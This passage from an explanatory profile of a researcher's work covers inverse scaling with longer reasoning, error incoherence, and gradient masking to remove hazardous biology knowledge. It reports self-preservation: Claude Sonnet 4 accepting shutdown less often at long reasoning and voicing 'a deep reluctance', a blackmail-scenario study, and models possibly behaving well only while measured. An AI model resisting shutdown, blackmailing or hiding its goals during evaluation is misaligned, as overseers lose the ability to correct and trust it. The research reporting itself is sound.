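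OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, did far better than the other models on calendars but was among the worst of the commercial models on clocks. Reasoning can help with counting days, and a model that reads only the year on a calendar could work out the weekday without looking at the grid. Reasoning helps less if the model has misjudged where a clock's hands point. Most models did better on well-known holidays than on dates that required counting, perhaps because they remembered some answers from training.

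The university announced the study in March 2025 under the headline *Informatics researchers discover AI can't tell the time*, a broad claim for a study that used 62 pictures. Saxena and colleagues called the work preliminary and the dataset intentionally small. All seven models date from 2024, so the scores don't show how current systems perform.

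## What did he find about reasoning and failure as an Anthropic Fellow?

As an Anthropic Fellow, Gema looked for tasks on which reasoning models do worse when they use more test-time compute, the computation performed while answering. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) calls this pattern inverse scaling.

Gema led the project. According to the contribution statement, he developed the tasks, designed the experiments, ran most of them and wrote most of the paper. Alexander Hägele and Runjin Chen ran some of the tests on open models, and Ethan Perez of Anthropic oversaw the work. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* came out in July 2025, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it that December. The machine-learning conference ICLR listed it as a poster in 2026.

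### How the team varied the length of reasoning

The team tested nine models: three Claude models, three from OpenAI's o-series, and the open models DeepSeek R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B. They measured the length of reasoning in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

In the controlled setup, they set how much each model should reason. They gave Claude and the open models a budget of up to 16,384 tokens in the prompt and told them to use all of it. For OpenAI's models, they chose the built-in low, medium or high setting. The models did not follow the budgets exactly, but they reasoned for longer when the budget was larger. The researchers compared average accuracy at each budget.

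In the natural setup, the team told each model to reason step by step but gave it no budget. Each model answered every question five times. The team ranked each question's five answers from shortest to longest, then compared accuracy across the ranks. Each rank has one answer to every question, so the long answers cannot look worse just because they come from harder questions.

### Counting an apple and an orange

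The simplest task was to count two things. In a typical question, you have an apple and an orange, a friend gives you a riddle about a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a Navel, and you have to work out how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. The team wrote 2,500 questions with one to five such distractors each, and another 2,500 with snippets of Python code instead.

With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 answered almost all the number riddles correctly. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to about 85–90% in both setups. DeepSeek R1 did much worse in the natural setup, falling from 70% to 30% on questions with five distractors. In their written reasoning, the models often considered the simple answer, then tried to work the distractors into the calculation.

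OpenAI's o3 mostly ignored the riddles but had trouble with questions that looked like famous puzzles. One question gave the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, as in the birthday paradox, and then asked how many rooms there were. In the controlled setup, o3 did better on these questions when the team added more distractors. Gema and colleagues think the extra text made the puzzle harder to recognise, so the model was less likely to apply a memorised solution.

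The effect depended on the type of distractor. Remarks about philosophy, cognitive bias or AI alignment lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. Accuracy did not decline on standard school arithmetic problems, even in a version with irrelevant facts added, though the models used fewer than 1,000 tokens on them.

### Predicting grades and solving logic puzzles

The second kind of task used real data. The models had to predict 500 students' grades from facts such as hours of study, hours of sleep and level of stress. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the true grades. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to study time and more to sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predict little. When the prompt included eight or sixteen students with their real grades, more reasoning no longer made the predictions worse for any model except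 o3-mini.

The team also used 200 logic grid puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out which person has which job, house and so on. The largest grids were eight by eight. Gema and colleagues estimated that solving one directly would take about 6,400 tokens, which was within the models' token limit.

The results were much more mixed than the paper's title suggests. This table shows how many of the nine models got clearly worse or better with longer reasoning. The others showed no clear trend.

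| Task | Controlled setup | Natural setup |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, with number riddles | 3 worse, 3 better | 7 worse, 0 better |
| Counting, with Python code | 3 worse, 3 better | 2 worse, 0 better |
| Predicting grades, no examples | 4 worse, 1 better | 2 worse, 0 better |
| Logic puzzles | 0 worse, 4 better | 9 worse, 0 better |

In total, the controlled setup produced ten declines and eleven improvements, while the natural setup produced twenty declines and no improvements. On the puzzles, DeepSeek R1 got worse in the controlled setup according to the paper's main text, but the summary table classes that result as noise.

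### Does long reasoning cause the errors?

A reader objected online that longer reasoning might be only a symptom of confusion, since a model that gets confused on a particular attempt may both reason for longer and answer wrongly.

This is a serious problem for the natural setup, because ranking five answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty but not for luck in each attempt. *Re²* (2026) supports the objection. It collected 128 answers to each problem and found that the longer ones were less accurate, typically because the model had made a serious mistake early on and rarely recovered.

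The objection applies much less to the controlled setup, because the researchers set the budget and average over every answer given under it. Confusion on single attempts therefore cannot explain why all three Claude models got worse at counting with larger budgets. Telling a model to use every token might itself cause overthinking, so the team also tried telling the models that they need not use the whole budget. The Claude models still got worse on the number riddles.

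Confusion does not explain everything in natural reasoning either. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) interrupted models after each step and made them answer. The models often had the right answer and then reasoned their way to a wrong one. Stopping at the first right answer would have raised accuracy by nearly ten points on average. That figure is an upper limit, since stopping there requires knowing the answer, and a model may pass through the right answer by luck. But luck should matter most in multiple-choice questions, and they found this kind of failure in only 11% of those, compared with 24% of open-ended questions.

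There is therefore good evidence that longer reasoning itself makes Claude models do worse on counting tasks. The evidence is weaker elsewhere, and weakest for the logic puzzles, where every model did worse on its own longer attempts but none clearly got worse when the researchers asked for more reasoning.

### Willingness to be turned off

Gema and colleagues also tested models on 15 sets of safety questions from earlier work by Perez and others. One set, Survival Instinct, has 953 questions about whether the model would object to its developers shutting it down. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being shut down in 60% of its answers, but this share fell to 47% as it reasoned for longer. Without reasoning, it tended to deny having any sense of self-preservation, while with a large reasoning budget it wrote of "a deep reluctance" about no longer being able to interact and help.

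A drop of 13 points over 953 questions is too large to be due to chance, but the result is narrow. The team focused on this set because its trends were clear, while most of the others were flat or noisy. Acceptance rose slightly in o3, from 72% to 76%, and stayed at about 71–72% in DeepSeek R1. Claude Sonnet 4 also often questioned whether its preference was real or only a "simulated response". Gema and colleagues concluded that safety tests should cover the full range of reasoning lengths, which is reasonable advice even if only one model in nine behaves this way.

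Later studies give more reasons for caution. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite trend, with one model showing almost half as much bias at a high reasoning setting as at a low one. Some of that drop may occur because longer reasoning can make models more likely to notice that they are being tested. What a model writes about survival may also have little influence on what it does. In *Thought Branches* (2025), researchers studied four reasoning models in a scenario where they could use blackmail. Statements about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had almost no effect on the final decision.

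### What studies in 2026 found

Distraction has remained a problem. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant documents, old chats or misleading passages to 11 existing tests. Misleading passages cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score from 77.8 to 48.0. The researchers also repeated Gema's method of ranking five answers by length, and found that accuracy fell with longer reasoning on all the tests and models they tried. This extends his result to more realistic tasks, but the confusion objection still applies.

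*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) describes a failure much like o3's with famous puzzles. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 98.8% of riddles with a trick, but only 30.1% of similar ones with a plain answer and no trick. GPT-5.4 fell from 91.1% to 43.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 97.8% to 91.1%, so a strong model can largely avoid the failure. These scores compare types of riddle, not lengths of reasoning, so they support Gema's explanation of the mistake more than his claim about test-time compute.

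More reasoning clearly helps on hard puzzles. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved 81 times as many logic puzzles at its highest reasoning setting as with no reasoning, although 35% of requests at the highest setting failed before the model returned an answer. This fits Gema's controlled results, where four models got better at logic puzzles with more reasoning.

Other work suggests that the best length depends on the question. According to *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), overthinking sets in at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length mattered little on questions a model nearly always or almost never gets right. On questions in between, accuracy peaked for answers near or slightly below the average length of the correct ones, and was lower for shorter or longer ones.

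### The Hot Mess of AI

Claude Sonnet 4 was also inconsistent when researchers asked it the same question about being turned off many times, giving a different response almost every time. This is one of the examples in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a 2026 paper on whether AI systems fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. Gema is the second of its five authors, after Hägele, who is a corresponding author along with Jascha Sohl-Dickstein.

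Hägele and colleagues split a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. Error incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its errors come entirely from inconsistency.

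Suppose three models answer the same four-option question many times, and A is the right option. Each answer becomes four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and a model's error is the average squared distance between its answers and the right answer. This is one of several measures in the paper, and all of them gave similar results.

| Model | A | B | C | D | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
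|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Guesses evenly | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Usually right | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.8 |

The best of the three models has the highest error incoherence. The measure describes what kind of errors a model makes, not how many.

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Error incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Because harder questions take longer, the team also split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half was more incoherent, although its accuracy was about the same. Asking for more reasoning, by contrast, improved accuracy on the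 science questions and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts also reduced incoherence, but an AI agent cannot do this with actions it can't undo, such as deleting a file or sending a payment.

Larger models were not consistently more or less incoherent. In the Qwen3 family, incoherence fell with size on easy questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the results were noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained small models to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues took this to mean that the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. They suggested that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady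 pursuit of a goal nobody intended.

Critics challenged this conclusion soon after the paper appeared. One argued that the word "incoherence" was misleading, because a model that almost never fails could still have an incoherence score close to 1. The critic also said that the abstract overemphasized cases where larger models were more incoherent, and that errors caused by a small model's lack of ability reveal little about the goals of a superintelligent one.

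One of the paper's authors agreed that the term had caused confusion and apologised for a hastily written blog post. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues use the term "error incoherence" and describe its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. The author defended the rest, saying that an AI secretly working towards its own goal would make consistent errors, which the method would count as bias. Elsewhere in the discussion, the critic noted that such an AI could seem friendly while researchers were measuring it. That is a strong point, since the method can only classify errors that appear in the test.

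Another critic questioned the comparison of longer and shorter attempts, because a long argument can make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one. Answers in the longer half might therefore vary more because of the questions, not the models. The authors do not appear to have replied publicly. The link between length and inconsistency is well supported, but its cause is still uncertain, and it is weak evidence about the way much more powerful systems would fail.

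### Removing dangerous knowledge from a model

Gema also contributed to a project on misuse. Developers can filter dangerous material, such as instructions for making weapons, out of the text they use for training, but filters make mistakes. One existing filter for hazardous biology catches 98% of hazardous documents, but fewer than half of the documents it removes are hazardous. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to confine such knowledge to one part of the model and then delete that part. Igor Shilov is first author, and Gema is in a group of five authors listed alphabetically, so his position doesn't show how much he contributed.

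The method, Selective Gradient Masking, reserves a small share of the model's parameters for the unwanted subject and treats three kinds of text differently during training.

- Text labelled as the unwanted subject can change only the reserved parameters.
- For some of the text labelled as safe, the reserved parameters are switched off, so the model learns to work without them.
- The remaining text, which may include unwanted material that the labels missed, trains the whole model in the normal way.

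After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. The method can tolerate labelling mistakes because, once the reserved part starts to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes that part too. In a test with English and Spanish stories, the team tried to remove Spanish but left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The remaining model performed as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

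The main test used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. At any given level of general knowledge, the new method removed more biology than filtering did, even when the filter also took out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method slightly reduced the model's general ability, and a developer would need about 5–6% more computing power to make up for the loss.

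The deletion was also hard to reverse. The model needed 350 steps of further training on biology to match an unfiltered model's knowledge of the subject, the same number as a model trained with the stricter filtering. A model that had "unlearned" biology after its training, by an existing method, needed only 50.

Shilov and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. Their models were far smaller than commercial ones and too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities, so the researchers measured how well the models predicted biology text instead. They also expect that a user could get around the method by putting the missing information into the prompt.
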